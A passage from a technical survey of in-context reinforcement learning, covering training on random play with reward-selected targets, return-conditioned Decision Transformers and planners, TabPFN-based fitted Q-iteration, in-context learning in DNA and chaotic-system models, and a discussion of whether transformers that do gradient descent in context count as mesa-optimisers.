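Training on random data can also match training for reward if the targets select for reward, as Q-targets do. One comparison used a five-armed bandit with only ten pulls, scoring random play as 0% and the best possible play as 100%. After one million training pulls, the model trained on random data with Q-targets had reached 85%, while RL², which collects new experience and changes its weights to earn more reward, had reached 59%. After five million, both were at about 93%.

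The method has trouble when reward is rare. In Key-to-Door with expert data, predicting the recorded actions worked better than learning values, because the sparse rewards provided little information for estimating values.

### Enough different tasks

None of these methods can work if the model can do well on all its training tasks by memorising them. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, an earlier study of ordinary in-context learning, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to name handwritten characters after seeing a few labelled examples. The models learned to use the examples when there were many different characters, most of them rare, and when the same character tended to appear several times in one sequence. With few characters, the models stored the names in their weights and largely ignored the examples. *Pretraining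 task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* reports a similar change as the number of training problems grew.

The word "non-Bayesian" in that title also applies to the decision-pretrained transformer. A perfect posterior sampler gives zero probability to tasks absent from its training data. If it trained on 80 goal squares, it would reach the other 20 only by accident, on the way to another square, and a reward on one of them would contradict every task it considered possible. The regret bound of Lee and colleagues has a matching limitation. It includes a factor C, the largest ratio between how common a task is in testing and how common it was in training. For a goal that never occurred in training, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The network's good results on held-out goals therefore depend on generalisation that the theorem does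 not explain.

This kind of generalisation may be fairly easy in Dark Room. Most experiments used about 80% of the squares as training goals, so a new goal usually has familiar goals next to it, and all the tasks share one set of rules. A stricter approach is to vary the rules too. According to *ICR-RL* (2025), a system called OmniRL trains on a huge number of artificial worlds in which both the rewards and the effects of actions are random. Memorising where rewards tend to be or what an action does is little use in the next world, so the model has to work out both from its context.

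*ICR-RL* points out that OmniRL needs massive training on records of reinforcement learning tasks and handles only worlds with a finite list of states and actions. OmniRL's records also come from several kinds of policy, so its success would not show that varied tasks alone are enough. A model trained to predict the next pull from random pulls on a million different bandits would still learn to choose at random. Variety makes the context useful to the model, but selection by reward determines whether the model uses that context to get more reward.

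### Enough different actions

Variety between tasks doesn't help if the records of each task leave out important actions. The theory in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* requires that the recorded player had some chance of taking any action that an optimal player would take after the same history. Its guarantee weakens by a factor of √L, where 1/L is the probability of the rarest combination of history and action in the data. With random pulls of two arms, any particular series of 20 pulls has a probability of about one in a million, so √L is at least 1,000. This is the worst case, and actual models can do better by treating similar histories alike.

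The researchers tested the effect of gaps with ten-armed bandits, seven of whose arms appeared in the records of each task. The model could estimate the value of the other three from their features. In 21% of tasks, after a game in which it had observed only the recorded arms, it chose an unrecorded arm that was worse than the best recorded one. Choosing the highest estimate favours arms whose value the model overestimates, and the records contain no pulls of the unrecorded arms to correct the mistake. A simpler version of the method chose a worse unrecorded arm in 26% of tasks. A standard penalty on the values of untried actions made no reliable difference.

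Random play has an advantage here because it tries everything, at least in small worlds. In some Dark Room experiments, value learning worked better with random data than with expert data, but the comparison of training targets above favoured expert data. Another comparison, with five training runs for each mixture, gave 8.3 with random data, 6.2 with expert data and 15.8 with equal parts of both, though the runs varied so much that the ranking is uncertain.

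Wide coverage is also hard to get from random play in large worlds. A random player in Key-to-Door seldom finds the key and then the door. Zisman and colleagues had trouble with their weakest demonstrator, whose data contained almost no examples of one step of the task. Good players can help even if a method doesn't need to copy them, because they reach places that random players rarely see.

### Context from the right task

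Varied tasks are useful across the training set, but each context should come from a single task. If two tasks look identical but reward opposite actions, a context that mixes records from both doesn't show which task the player now faces, however long the context is.

*From Weak Data to Strong Policy* includes a simple experiment on this question. The model has to choose whichever of eleven actions is closest to a hidden goal, a number between −0.9 and 0.9. Its context contains earlier actions and their rewards.

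| Context | Closest action chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7% |
| Two steps from the present task | 88.5% |
| Two steps from an unrelated task | 11.7% |
| Two steps from the present task and 24 more from the same task | 95.4% |
| The goal itself | 95.5% |

Performance was no better with unrelated records in the context than with an empty context. In a companion experiment, adding 24 unrelated steps to two relevant ones lowered the success rate only slightly, from 88.1% to 86.9%. A longer context therefore improves performance only if it contains more evidence about the current task.

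### Where the selection enters

The table shows where each method's actions come from and where reward favours some actions over others. The last row describes the random-data versions of algorithm distillation and the decision-pretrained transformer that Chen and Paternain tested.

| Method | Source of the recorded actions | What the model learns to predict | Place of reward-based selection |
|---|---|---|---|
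| Algorithm distillation | A learning agent | The agent's next action | The agent's own training |
| Noise schedule | An oracle or trained agent with falling noise | The demonstrator's next action | The policy underneath the noise |
| Decision-pretrained transformer | Any player, including a random one | The best action in the task | The labels |
| Decision Importance Transformer | Mediocre play, with optimal moves mixed in for Dark Room | The recorded action | The weights in the loss, and partly the recorded actions |
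| State-Action Distillation | Random play | The action that did best in trial runs | The comparison of trial runs |
| Q-targets | Random, mediocre or expert play | The value of each action | The training target and the choice of the highest value |
| Plain prediction of random play | Random play | A random action | None, and the models earned very little reward |

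## Predictors of random behaviour, given a target or a planner

A transformer trained to predict random play will itself play at random, whatever rewards its context contains. But if it also predicts rewards, it has learned which actions tend to lead to reward, and a user can select actions on that basis at the time of use, without labels or further training. One way is outcome conditioning, in which the model predicts which action is likely given that a good result follows. Another is to add a planner, a separate program that tries out actions in the model's predictions and carries out the one with the best predicted result.

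### One predictor of random pulls, used three ways

Take the two-armed bandit again, with arms that pay 80% and 20% of the time, after one unpaid pull of A. A model trained on random pulls and their rewards expects either arm next with equal probability, but predicts that B would pay with probability 0.68 and A with probability 0.32. If the user specifies that the next pull pays, Bayes' rule combines these predictions:

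P(B | next pull pays) = (0.5 × 0.68) / (0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.32) = 0.68

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general form:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here s is what the model has seen so far, g is the return the user asks for, and β is the policy that produced the data. The model gives each action its probability under β, multiplied by how much more likely the action makes the requested return.

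The conditioned model improves as its context fills, until the rewards have made clear which arm is better. It then pulls that arm with probability 0.8 and averages a reward of 0.68 per pull. Conditioning on ten rewarded pulls in a row would not raise this average. Later random pulls are rewarded half the time whichever arm is better, so their rewards carry no information about the present pull.

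A planner that takes the arm with the higher predicted reward is not subject to that limit. Its average reward is 0.68 on the second pull, 0.74 on the fourth and 0.79 on the tenth, and approaches 0.8 with further pulls.

| Use of the same predictor | Probability of B after A paid nothing | Average reward, second pull | Average reward in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample the next action | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
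| Sample it, given that the pull pays | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Take the arm with the higher predicted reward | 1 | 0.68 | 0.8 |

If the conditioned model always took its most probable action, it would get the same results as the planner, because both arms are equally likely in random data and only the predicted rewards make one more probable than the other.

Training on random data also prevents self-delusion. A random player pulls arm A equally often whichever arm is better, so its actions give no evidence about the task, and the model learns about the task from rewards alone. Relying on rewards alone remains correct when a planner chooses the arms, because the planner uses only information in the context.

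Conditioning helps more when the actions' success rates differ more. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, measures this difference by dividing the standard deviation of the success rates by their mean and squaring the result. Once the better arm is known, this gives (0.3 / 0.5)² = 0.36 for the bandit, and conditioning raises the success rate by exactly 36%, from 0.5 to 0.68. In Russo's example, the arms succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and conditioning raises the success rate from 0.5 to only 0.50005. A planner with accurate predictions would succeed with probability 0.505.

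### When a greedy planner gets stuck

A planner that always takes the highest predicted reward never explores on purpose. This does no harm in the bandit above, because the two arms' reward probabilities add up to 1, so every pull gives information about both. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) mentions such bandits as a case where greedy choice succeeds. Its general condition for success is that knowing a worse arm's exact average reward must be enough to show that the arm is worse. In the bandit above, an arm that gives a reward 20% of the time must be the worse one, because the other arm's probability is then 80%.

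The condition fails when the arms are independent. Suppose A gives a reward 60% of the time in every task, while B gives one 90% of the time in half of the tasks and 10% in the other half. The predicted reward is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, so the greedy planner always pulls A and never learns how often B gives a reward. A player who tested B thoroughly would eventually average a reward of 0.75 per pull across tasks.

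Slivkins and colleagues describe how a player can get stuck on a worse arm even after trying every arm. If the best arm gives no reward on its only trial and another arm does, a player who always picks the arm with the highest average reward will never return to the best one. They prove that whenever the condition fails, greedy choice has some chance, which may be very small, of staying on a worse arm forever.

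Outcome conditioning explores here because it samples actions. It would pull B with probability 0.45 at first, and its long-run average reward would be about 0.65, better than the greedy planner's 0.6. A planner that looks further ahead can also explore. With two pulls left, trying B and then choosing the better-looking arm has an expected total reward of 1.21, compared with 1.20 for pulling A twice. To calculate this, the planner needs the predictions that would follow each possible reward, which it can get from an in-context predictor by adding imagined rewards to the context.

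### Asking for a high return

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known system for outcome conditioning. Before each state and action, the training sequences contain the return-to-go, which is the total reward the recorded player went on to collect. The transformer learns to predict the action from the return-to-go, the state and the earlier items in the sequence. At test time the future reward is unknown, so the user enters a desired total and subtracts each reward as it arrives.

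Chen and colleagues first tried this on shortest paths. They generated a random graph with 20 nodes and recorded 1,000 random walks of ten steps each. The reward was −1 for each step that was not at the goal, so a high return meant a short path. The trained model found paths nearly as short as the shortest possible ones. About 16% of its paths did not appear in any single recorded walk, but combined pieces of several.

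In this demonstration the model proposed its own returns-to-go, and the preference for short paths came from an added rule that multiplied the probability of each path length k by (11 − k)¹⁰. The rule raised the probability of a three-step path relative to a six-step path by a factor of about 110. The graph stayed the same throughout and each attempt was separate, so the experiment shows good behaviour from random data but not improvement by trial and error.

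A second experiment used a version of Key-to-Door in which the player passes through a room with a key, an empty room, and a room with a door. The player is rewarded at the door only if they took the key. Random players succeeded 3.1% of the time. The Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time after training on 1,000 of their games and 94.6% after 10,000. Plain imitation of all the games succeeded less than 2% of the time, but imitation of only the successful games reached 69.9% and 95.1%, respectively. Training only on successful games thus worked about as well as training on all games and then prompting the model for success.

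This becomes in-context reinforcement learning only if the context spans several attempts at an unfamiliar task. *In-context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the design this way and trains on finished records without learning histories. Its model explored because its action predictions reflected its uncertainty about the task, much as the conditioned bandit predictor tries both arms while its uncertainty remains.

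### Luck, coverage and stitching

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out when a model that fits its data perfectly will achieve the return the user asks for. The average shortfall is at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²

where H is the number of steps, α is the smallest probability, over starting states, that the recorded player achieved the requested return, and ε is the largest probability that an action has something other than its usual result. The target must also fall by the amount of each reward received. If nothing is left to chance after the start, ε is zero, and asking for the best possible return produces it, provided that the recorded player sometimes achieved it.

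Chance can make a high target harmful because, as Russo puts it, imitating successful actions "cannot re-create the luck". Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.9, and another gives 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Random players get a return of 1 only from the second action, so a model given a target of 1 always chooses that action and averages 0.1, less than the random players' 0.5. A target of 0.9 would fix this, but the user would have to know to choose it.

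Russo also proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. The two results are compatible because Russo's covers a yes-or-no outcome that is itself the objective, whereas in the gamble a return of exactly 1 is a poor proxy for a high average.

Unbalanced data can be harmful too. In another example, the good action succeeds 90% of the time but the recorded player chose it only 10% of the time, while the bad action succeeds 10% of the time and was chosen 90% of the time. Conditioning on success then selects each action half the time, because the player's preference for the bad action cancels the evidence from the rewards. If the player had chosen uniformly at random, conditioning on success would select the good action 90% of the time.

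Random data is weak on coverage. A random player may take any sequence of actions, so α is never zero in a finite game without chance, but it can be tiny. In a Dark Room with five actions and 20-step episodes, if the goal is six steps away and can be reached by 20 shortest routes, a random player has about a one in five trillion chance of walking straight there and staying. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a four-state world in which the number of trajectories needed grows about tenfold with every two extra steps. Methods that learn the value of actions can work with much less data, because they need examples of each step but not of a whole good run.

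The problem also appeared in an experiment with a random walker that drifted across a plane. The reward was +1 per step in a central region and −1 per step in a ring around it. Walks that reached the centre usually spent longer in the ring than in the centre, so records with a positive return were rare, and neither return-conditioned method learned to achieve one. When the reward instead decreased gradually with distance from the centre, both did well, though not as well as a method that learned values.

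Conditioning also has trouble with stitching, which means combining the good parts of different records. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) gives an example with two trajectories. One takes a detour to a middle point and then goes to the goal, for a return of −3. The other goes straight to the middle point but then takes a wrong turn, for a return of −11. The best route joins the start of the second to the end of the first, for a return of −2. A model asked for a high return takes the detour, because the direct first move appears only with the return of −11. Q-learning finds the best route because it estimates the value of each move separately. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that infinite data does not solve this problem in general. Random play is an easier case, since enough of it would eventually include the best route, but this may again take an enormous amount of data.

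### The three-card game

Outcome conditioning has a further problem, which Douglas and colleagues illustrate with a card game. The player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Choosing diamonds all three times always wins. Choosing hearts first wins with probability one half, whatever the player chooses next. Any other sequence loses. The best strategy is therefore to choose diamonds every time.

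Random players open with diamonds half the time but then complete the set only one time in four, so they win 1/8 of all games that way. They win another 1/4 of all games by opening with hearts, so only 1/3 of wins begin with diamonds. A model trained on these players' games and conditioned on winning will therefore open with diamonds with probability 1/3, although diamonds is the best opening.

The model's prediction is correct for random players, who usually waste a good opening, but wrong for the conditioned model itself, which would play diamonds twice more and win every time. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence. The model chooses its first move as if a random player would make the others. Overall, it wins with probability 2/3, which is better than the random players' 3/8 but not always.

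A short-sighted planner that scores each opening by how often random players went on to win does worse. It gives hearts 1/2 and diamonds 1/4, so it always opens with hearts and wins half of its games. State-Action Distillation has a similar weakness, because it follows each trial move with random ones. A planner that searches through all three cards finds the winning sequence immediately.

Retraining the model on its own conditioned play and then asking it to win again also solves the problem. In the first round, the model learns to complete the set of diamonds after opening with one. Opening with a diamond then wins every time and opening with a heart wins half the time, so each further round doubles the odds that the model opens with a diamond.

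| Rounds of conditioning | Probability of opening with diamonds | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random play) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| 5 | 8/9 | 17/18 |

The best opening becomes less likely at first and then more likely, even though the chance of winning rises in every round. Someone who looked only at the first card after one round would conclude that the method was failing.

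Douglas and colleagues prove that such repetition leads to an optimal policy in finite games with a win-or-lose outcome, if the starting policy gives every action some probability. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove convergence for a broader class of tasks. The limit is the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes took, which makes random play a safe starting point. For a single choice, the policy after k rounds is

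πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) R(a)ᵏ

where R(a) is the average reward of action a. With arms that pay 80% and 20% of the time, three rounds put 98% of the pulls on the better one. Russo's nearly equal arms would need about 230 rounds to reach 99%.

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on tic-tac-toe against a random opponent. They trained a transformer on all 255,168 possible games. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. When the model was asked to win and moved first, it scored 0.71. It scored 0.82 after one round of retraining on 10,000 of its own games, and 0.83 after a second round.

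### Planning with in-context predictions

A planner can use a sequence model for different ends without changing the network or its training. *Sequence modeling solutions for reinforcement learning problems* (Janner, 2022) describes the Trajectory Transformer, which predicts states, actions and rewards in recorded play. The planner uses beam search, which extends several candidate sequences step by step and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. If the score is the probability of the sequence, the system imitates the recorded players. If a desired end state is also added to the input, the system heads for that state. If the score is predicted reward, the system tries to maximize reward, and in simulated running tasks it did about as well as the best earlier methods for learning from recorded data.

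*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2025) extended planning to unfamiliar tasks. Its method, Distillation for In-Context Planning, trains a transformer on learning histories with two losses. The first is the usual loss for predicting actions. The second is for predicting the next reward, the next observation and the return-to-go after an action. Because the model makes these predictions from its context, it can infer the rules of a new task as experience accumulates.

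Before each move, the system does the following:

1. The model proposes several actions and predicts the result of each.
2. The planner adds these imagined steps to copies of the context and asks the model to continue from there.
3. It ranks the sequences by their predicted rewards so far plus the predicted return-to-go, and keeps the best ones.
4. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes what really happens, and plans again.

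In Dark Room, the planner considered all five actions at each step and kept ten sequences. In the robot tasks, it looked only one step ahead and compared ten proposed actions. The table gives success rates on new versions of five robot-arm tasks with algorithm distillation and the in-context decision transformer. The latter is a related model that makes a high-level decision and then chooses a series of actions to carry it out.

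| Task | Algorithm distillation | The same with planning | In-context decision transformer | The same with planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 86% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Push | 88% | 87% | 94% | 100% |
| Pick and place | 96% | 97% | 95% | 100% |
| Sweep | 67% | 71% | 96% | 100% |
| Insert a peg | 73% | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Planning clearly helped on the hardest task and made little difference where the model already did well. To test whether the extra training loss caused the gain, Son and colleagues trained models with that loss but switched the planner off. These models did about as well as models trained without the loss, so the gain came from using the predictions to choose actions.

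But the planner could not make up for poor data. When the histories came from SAC, a reinforcement learning algorithm not tuned for these tasks, the decision transformer succeeded at sweeping 4% of the time without planning and 3% with it. Its success rate on peg insertion rose only from 1% to 3%. The planner can choose only among actions that the model proposes, so it can't find a good action that the model almost never proposes.

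None of these models was trained on random play. In principle the method could use it, because an action's effects don't depend on who chose the action. Son and colleagues make this point about their own data, arguing that predictions of an action's results don't inherit the source algorithm's slow learning. The predicted return-to-go does depend on the player, because it estimates how well the recorded player went on to do. With random data, that prediction would bring back the problem of the three-card game, unless the planner searched far enough ahead not to need the prediction.

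### A predictor that never saw reinforcement learning

*ICR-RL* uses TabPFN, a predictor whose training data contained no trajectories. TabPFN is a transformer trained on millions of small artificial tables, produced by randomly generated chains of cause and effect. Given rows with known answers, it predicts the answer for a new row. Its weights stay frozen, and the surrounding program supplies everything specific to reinforcement learning.

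The program turns experience into a table in which each row holds a state, an action and a number. At first the number is the reward that followed. The program then uses TabPFN's own value estimates to replace the number with a Q-target:

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the next state and Q the estimated value. Repeating this carries information about later rewards back to earlier actions. It is a standard procedure called fitted Q-iteration, except that TabPFN rereads a revised table where an ordinary network would change its weights.

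The program usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes a random one, though random actions become rarer in later episodes. It keeps a new episode only if its return exceeds the 95th percentile of the returns already in the table. The program therefore selects for reward when it chooses actions, revises its value estimates and filters episodes.

The system learned three classic control tasks within 250 episodes: balancing a pole on a cart, rocking a car up a hill, and swinging up a two-part arm. It was competitive with DQN and outperformed PPO and the closely related TRPO. This is surprising because TabPFN was trained on tables with independent rows and fixed answers, while in these tasks successive moves depend on each other and the program keeps revising the answers.

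The researchers had to reshape the rewards to give the system a continuous signal of progress. With sparse rewards, TabPFN did poorly, but TabICL, a similar predictor trained on different tables, learned the pole task much better under the same procedure. Memory was also a limit. Once the table was full, replacing the oldest episodes with the newest worked worst, perhaps because it discarded rare successes. Removing near-duplicate rows worked best and allowed learning to continue for hundreds of episodes.

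### Which part is the learner

Removing one part at a time helps to separate the contributions of the predictor and the added procedure. Without its context, the bandit predictor would expect a reward of 0.5 from each arm on every pull, and no planner could do better than chance. The predictor is therefore what infers which arm is better. Without the planner or the request for reward, it makes the same inference but still pulls at random.

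The procedure also determines whether the behaviour favours high or low reward. Nothing in the training of the bandit model or the Decision Transformer makes high reward the default. If the user asks for an unrewarded pull, the bandit model has a 0.68 probability of choosing the arm that looks worse. The Decision Transformer's actual returns likewise rose and fell with the requested ones on every task tested.

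The learner seems to be the combination, though how much each part contributes varies between systems. In ICR-RL, the program contains most of what makes the system a reinforcement learning algorithm, and TabPFN contributes only a very flexible way of fitting tables. The system as a whole meets the conditions for in-context reinforcement learning, but TabPFN alone does not choose actions. By contrast, the models of Son and colleagues were trained on the records of a learner and still improve by trial and error when the planner is off.

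Retraining can also change the division. Douglas and colleagues retrained their tic-tac-toe model on games it had played while trying to win, and also tested it without asking for a win. Its score when moving first rose from 0.57 to 0.77 over two rounds of retraining, higher than the original model had scored when asked to win. Its score when moving second did not improve, probably because it had moved first in all the retraining games. In the positions those games covered, the preference for winning moves was now in the weights, so it remained even without the request.

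## Sequences from physical, biological and computational processes

Unlike records of random play, which contain actions and usually rewards, DNA sequences, cellular automata and recordings of a swinging pendulum contain neither. Researchers have found that networks trained on such sequences learn new rules in context, train faster on text, or predict chess moves better. These results measure how well a model predicts, or how much one round of training helps the next. They don't measure in-context reinforcement learning, though they can look like it.

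### New rules for a DNA model

Evo2 is a family of networks, with up to 40 billion weights, that learned to predict the next letter in DNA. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, tested whether it could infer rules unrelated to biology. They prepared 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, for example by reversing it or flipping every bit. In each trial, two randomly chosen DNA letters stood for 0 and 1, and a third separated the examples. The model received between 1 and 128 solved examples and then a new string to transform. An answer counted as correct only if all eight bits were right.

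With one example, Evo2 did far worse than a baseline that always gives the most common answer in the prompt. Its accuracy then rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the examples, and its two larger versions passed 40% at 128 examples. The baseline did not improve. The Qwen3 language models received the same problems written in random digits. The largest, which took somewhat more computation to train than Evo2, reached about 35%.

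Some of this success could come from copying. If a rule depends on only one or two bits, an earlier example that agrees on those bits contains the right answer. Flipping every bit is a stricter test, because each string has its own answer and the new string never appears among the examples. Evo2 got this rule right in five of eight trials (62.5%), and Qwen3 in none. Eight trials per rule is a small sample, but a random guess would have only a 1 in 256 chance of being right.

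The comparison with Qwen3 is less informative than it looks, because Qwen3 easily learns to repeat a string when the examples come in a familiar layout but did so in only one of eight trials with this one. Breslow and colleagues therefore present their result as proof that a DNA model can learn in context, not that it does so better than a language model.

This is clear evidence that in-context learning doesn't require training on human text. The weights were frozen and the rules were far from anything in the training data. But the model took no actions and earned no reward, which is also true of in-context regression.

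### Copying or working out the rule

Chaotic systems are a harder test of prediction because small errors grow exponentially. *Panda* (Lai, Bao and Gilpin, 2025) trained a forecaster entirely on artificial chaotic systems. A program altered and combined 129 known systems, such as the double pendulum, and discarded any result that settled down, repeated itself or grew without bound, which left about 20,000 systems for training. The forecaster predicted 9,300 other systems, all derived from known systems kept out of training, better than several larger forecasters did.

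Variety mattered here, as it did for bandits and regression. When the group held total data constant and raised the number of different systems from about 156 to 20,000, errors on new systems fell steadily. *Panda* also forecast real recordings of a double pendulum, crawling worms and electronic circuits. *ChaosNexus* (2025) reports that models trained on artificial chaotic systems predicted weather better than general forecasters trained on much more data.

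A good forecast does not prove that the model has learned how the system behaves. In *Context parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) tested a procedure that needs no training. It finds the earlier stretch of a series that best matches the last few points, then copies what came next. On 135 chaotic systems, with 512 points of context, it beat six trained forecasters. The best transformer among them, Chronos, often copies in the same way. The forecasts of several others drifted towards the average of the series.

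Chronos does more than copy, since it beat the copying procedure when the context was short, perhaps by continuing the latest trend. Zhang and Gilpin did not test *Panda*, so it's unclear whether it would beat copying. Its developers had it predict a whole stretch at once, partly because models that read a series one observation at a time tend to copy. Predicting a whole stretch also makes *Panda* a less direct guide to what next-item prediction produces.

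The series 8, 4, 2 shows how copying differs from finding a rule. A model that copies by matching one point at a time finds the earlier value closest to 2, which is 4, and predicts the 2 that followed it. It then keeps predicting 2. A model that infers that each value is half the previous one predicts 1.

Copying gets better with more context, but slowly in complicated systems. Zhang and Gilpin derive the relation

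error ∝ L^(−1/d)

where L is the length of the context and d is the fractal dimension of the region in which the system moves, a measure of how much room there is for it to avoid its earlier states. Halving the error takes four times as much context if d is 2, and 32 times as much if d is 5.

Events with no precedent in the context are even harder to predict. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested *Panda* and a newer version of Chronos on a simulated food chain, and neither predicted its collapse. *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (2025) describes a forecaster that reproduces a new system's long-run behaviour from context alone, but it also has severe difficulty with tipping points.

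Learning by trial and error requires this kind of departure from earlier behavior. An agent in Dark Room that has never found the reward has no successful behavior to copy, and continuing the pattern of its earlier episodes would produce another failure.

### Gradient descent while reading

Some transformers fit a rule to their context. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained models on sequences from simple simulated systems. In the simplest kind, each observation is the previous one multiplied by a hidden matrix, which the model has to infer from the sequence. Training minimised the squared error in predicting the next observation.

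The group suspected that such a model builds a small model of the sequence during its forward pass, the computation that leads from input to output with the weights fixed. This small model is a matrix Φ that predicts each observation from the one before. Its error on the sequence so far is

L(Φ) = ½ Σₖ ‖sₖ₊₁ − Φsₖ‖²

where the sum covers all pairs of neighbouring observations already in the context. The network can lower this error by gradient descent on Φ.

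With the series 8, 4, 2, Φ is a single number φ, and

L(φ) = ½(4 − 8φ)² + ½(2 − 4φ)²

At φ = 0 the slope of L is −40. One step of size 1/80 moves φ to 40/80 = 0.5, which happens to bring the error to zero. The prediction is then 0.5 × 2 = 1. The network's weights have not changed, because φ exists only in the temporary activity that the context produces.

von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of a simplified form of attention can carry out one such step exactly. They then trained a one-layer network of this kind in the ordinary way, and it ended up doing almost precisely that. A network with six layers behaved like six steps of a faster method, which also rescales the data to make the problem easier to solve. In full transformers with three or seven attention layers, the error fell with context length almost exactly as it did for three or seven steps of this method.

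They found further evidence inside the full transformers. The first layer joins each observation to the one before it, creating the pairs summed in L. The researchers could read off the next observation more and more accurately in later layers, as expected if each layer improved the fit. The theory also described models trained on systems with hidden parts or nonlinear rules, once they accounted for how early layers transform the observations.

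Copying and fitting a matrix suit different problems, so these findings need not conflict with the evidence for copying. Searching for the closest earlier match works badly when each observation consists of many numbers, because close matches become rare. Fitting a matrix still works well if the context grows in proportion to the size of each observation. Most systems in the copying experiments had only three to six variables, tended to return close to earlier states, and followed laws that no single matrix describes. Which method a transformer learns probably depends on its training data, its loss and how it reads a series.

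The fitting method also worked on a task the models had not trained on. When the group gave them pairs of inputs and answers from a new linear regression problem, the errors rose briefly, then fell as the examples accumulated. The errors rose at first because the first layer joins all neighbours, including each answer and the unrelated input after it.

L contains only observations the model has already received, so the model's current output cannot change them. The optimisation adjusts Φ to fit these observations, and the model then uses Φ to make a prediction. If the series were the temperature of a room, this would make the forecast more accurate, but it would not make the model prefer a warm room to a cold one.

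### Whether this is an inner optimiser

In AI safety, a "mesa-optimiser" is a trained model that is itself an optimiser. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2019, define an optimiser as a system that searches among possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents internally. The worry is that such a model's objective might differ from the one its developers trained it for.

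The term arguably applies here. The network searches among possible values of Φ, scores them with L, and uses gradient descent, a standard optimisation method. The definition doesn't require the objective to be about the world. If it did, the gradient descent that trains neural networks would not count as optimisation either.

Critics object that the network doesn't represent its objective. It computes one update, which happens to match a gradient step on the squared error, and no part of it could work out the right step for a different objective. Suppose the series is 8, 4, 2, 1, 5, and a user suspects that the final 5 is a mistake. Minimising the absolute error would keep φ at 0.5, while minimising the squared error moves it to 0.55, but the user cannot make the network switch. The critics add that nearly every program would be an optimiser if a fixed computation counted as optimising whatever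 quantity it happens to lower.

However, the ability to switch objectives can come in degrees. A network might have a setting that selects among three measures of error, or it might need a change to a few weights before it minimised something new. It's hard to say how much of a circuit someone could replace before it stopped being the same optimiser, and no definition so far gives an exact threshold.

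The content of the objective matters more for goal pursuit than the disagreement over the word, and there is little dispute about that content. The network does not choose its outputs by working out what they would cause. The experiments undermine one argument for dismissing inner optimisers, that optimisation inside a network would be too inefficient for training to produce. But they give no reason to expect an inner objective learned from passive sequences to concern outcomes in the world.

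### Passive data as preparation

Other experiments train a model on passive data before training it on a different task. The passive data often comes from elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, which produce anything from a blank row to patterns that look random.

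In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024), Zhang, Patel and colleagues trained separate copies of GPT-2, an early language model, to predict automata with different rules. They then froze the core of each model and trained new input and output layers for other tasks. For chess, the models learned from games by players rated 2200 or higher, and the task was to predict the next move. In simpler puzzles, the task was to continue a sequence of shapes that changed colour, turned or moved.

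Models trained on more complex automata generally did better. The correlation between complexity and performance was 0.73 for the easy puzzles, 0.39 for the hard ones and 0.44 for chess, so complexity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in chess accuracy. The best chess results came from automata with structured but hard-to-predict patterns, while models trained on some chaotic automata did poorly. Control models trained on an automaton's states in shuffled order took much longer to learn the easy puzzles, so the way the patterns develop over time was important.

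The models learned everything specific to chess from the human records, through the layers that the group retrained. The frozen core, trained on automata, provided general features that those layers could use. The models were scored on the share of human moves they predicted and never played for a result, so copying a strong player's blunder would have counted as a success.

Each of these models was trained on only one rule, which it could store in its weights. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) instead gave each sequence its own rule. A small network, with new random weights for each sequence, determined how the cells of a 12-by-12 grid changed. The researchers kept only sequences that a standard compression program could not shrink to less than half their size. To predict such a sequence well, a model has to infer the rule from context.

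After warming up the models on 164 million tokens of this data (a token is one item in a sequence), the group trained them on ordinary text, mathematics or code, updating all their weights. The largest model, with 3 billion weights, reached a perplexity about 6% lower than the same model without the warm-up. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the loss fell by about 0.06. The model also needed up to 1.6 times less data to reach the same performance. A warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text, about ten times as much data, helped less.

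The benefit came mainly from the attention layers, since resetting them before the language training did the most damage. After the warm-up, the models had 22 times as many attention heads that match the current pattern to an earlier one as randomly initialised networks. These heads are part of a well-known circuit for copying what followed the earlier pattern. Training on automata therefore seems to teach a general skill of using context, but the later improvements were in predicting text and, to a small extent, solving problems. For example, with 32 attempts per problem, the share of school mathematics problems solved rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

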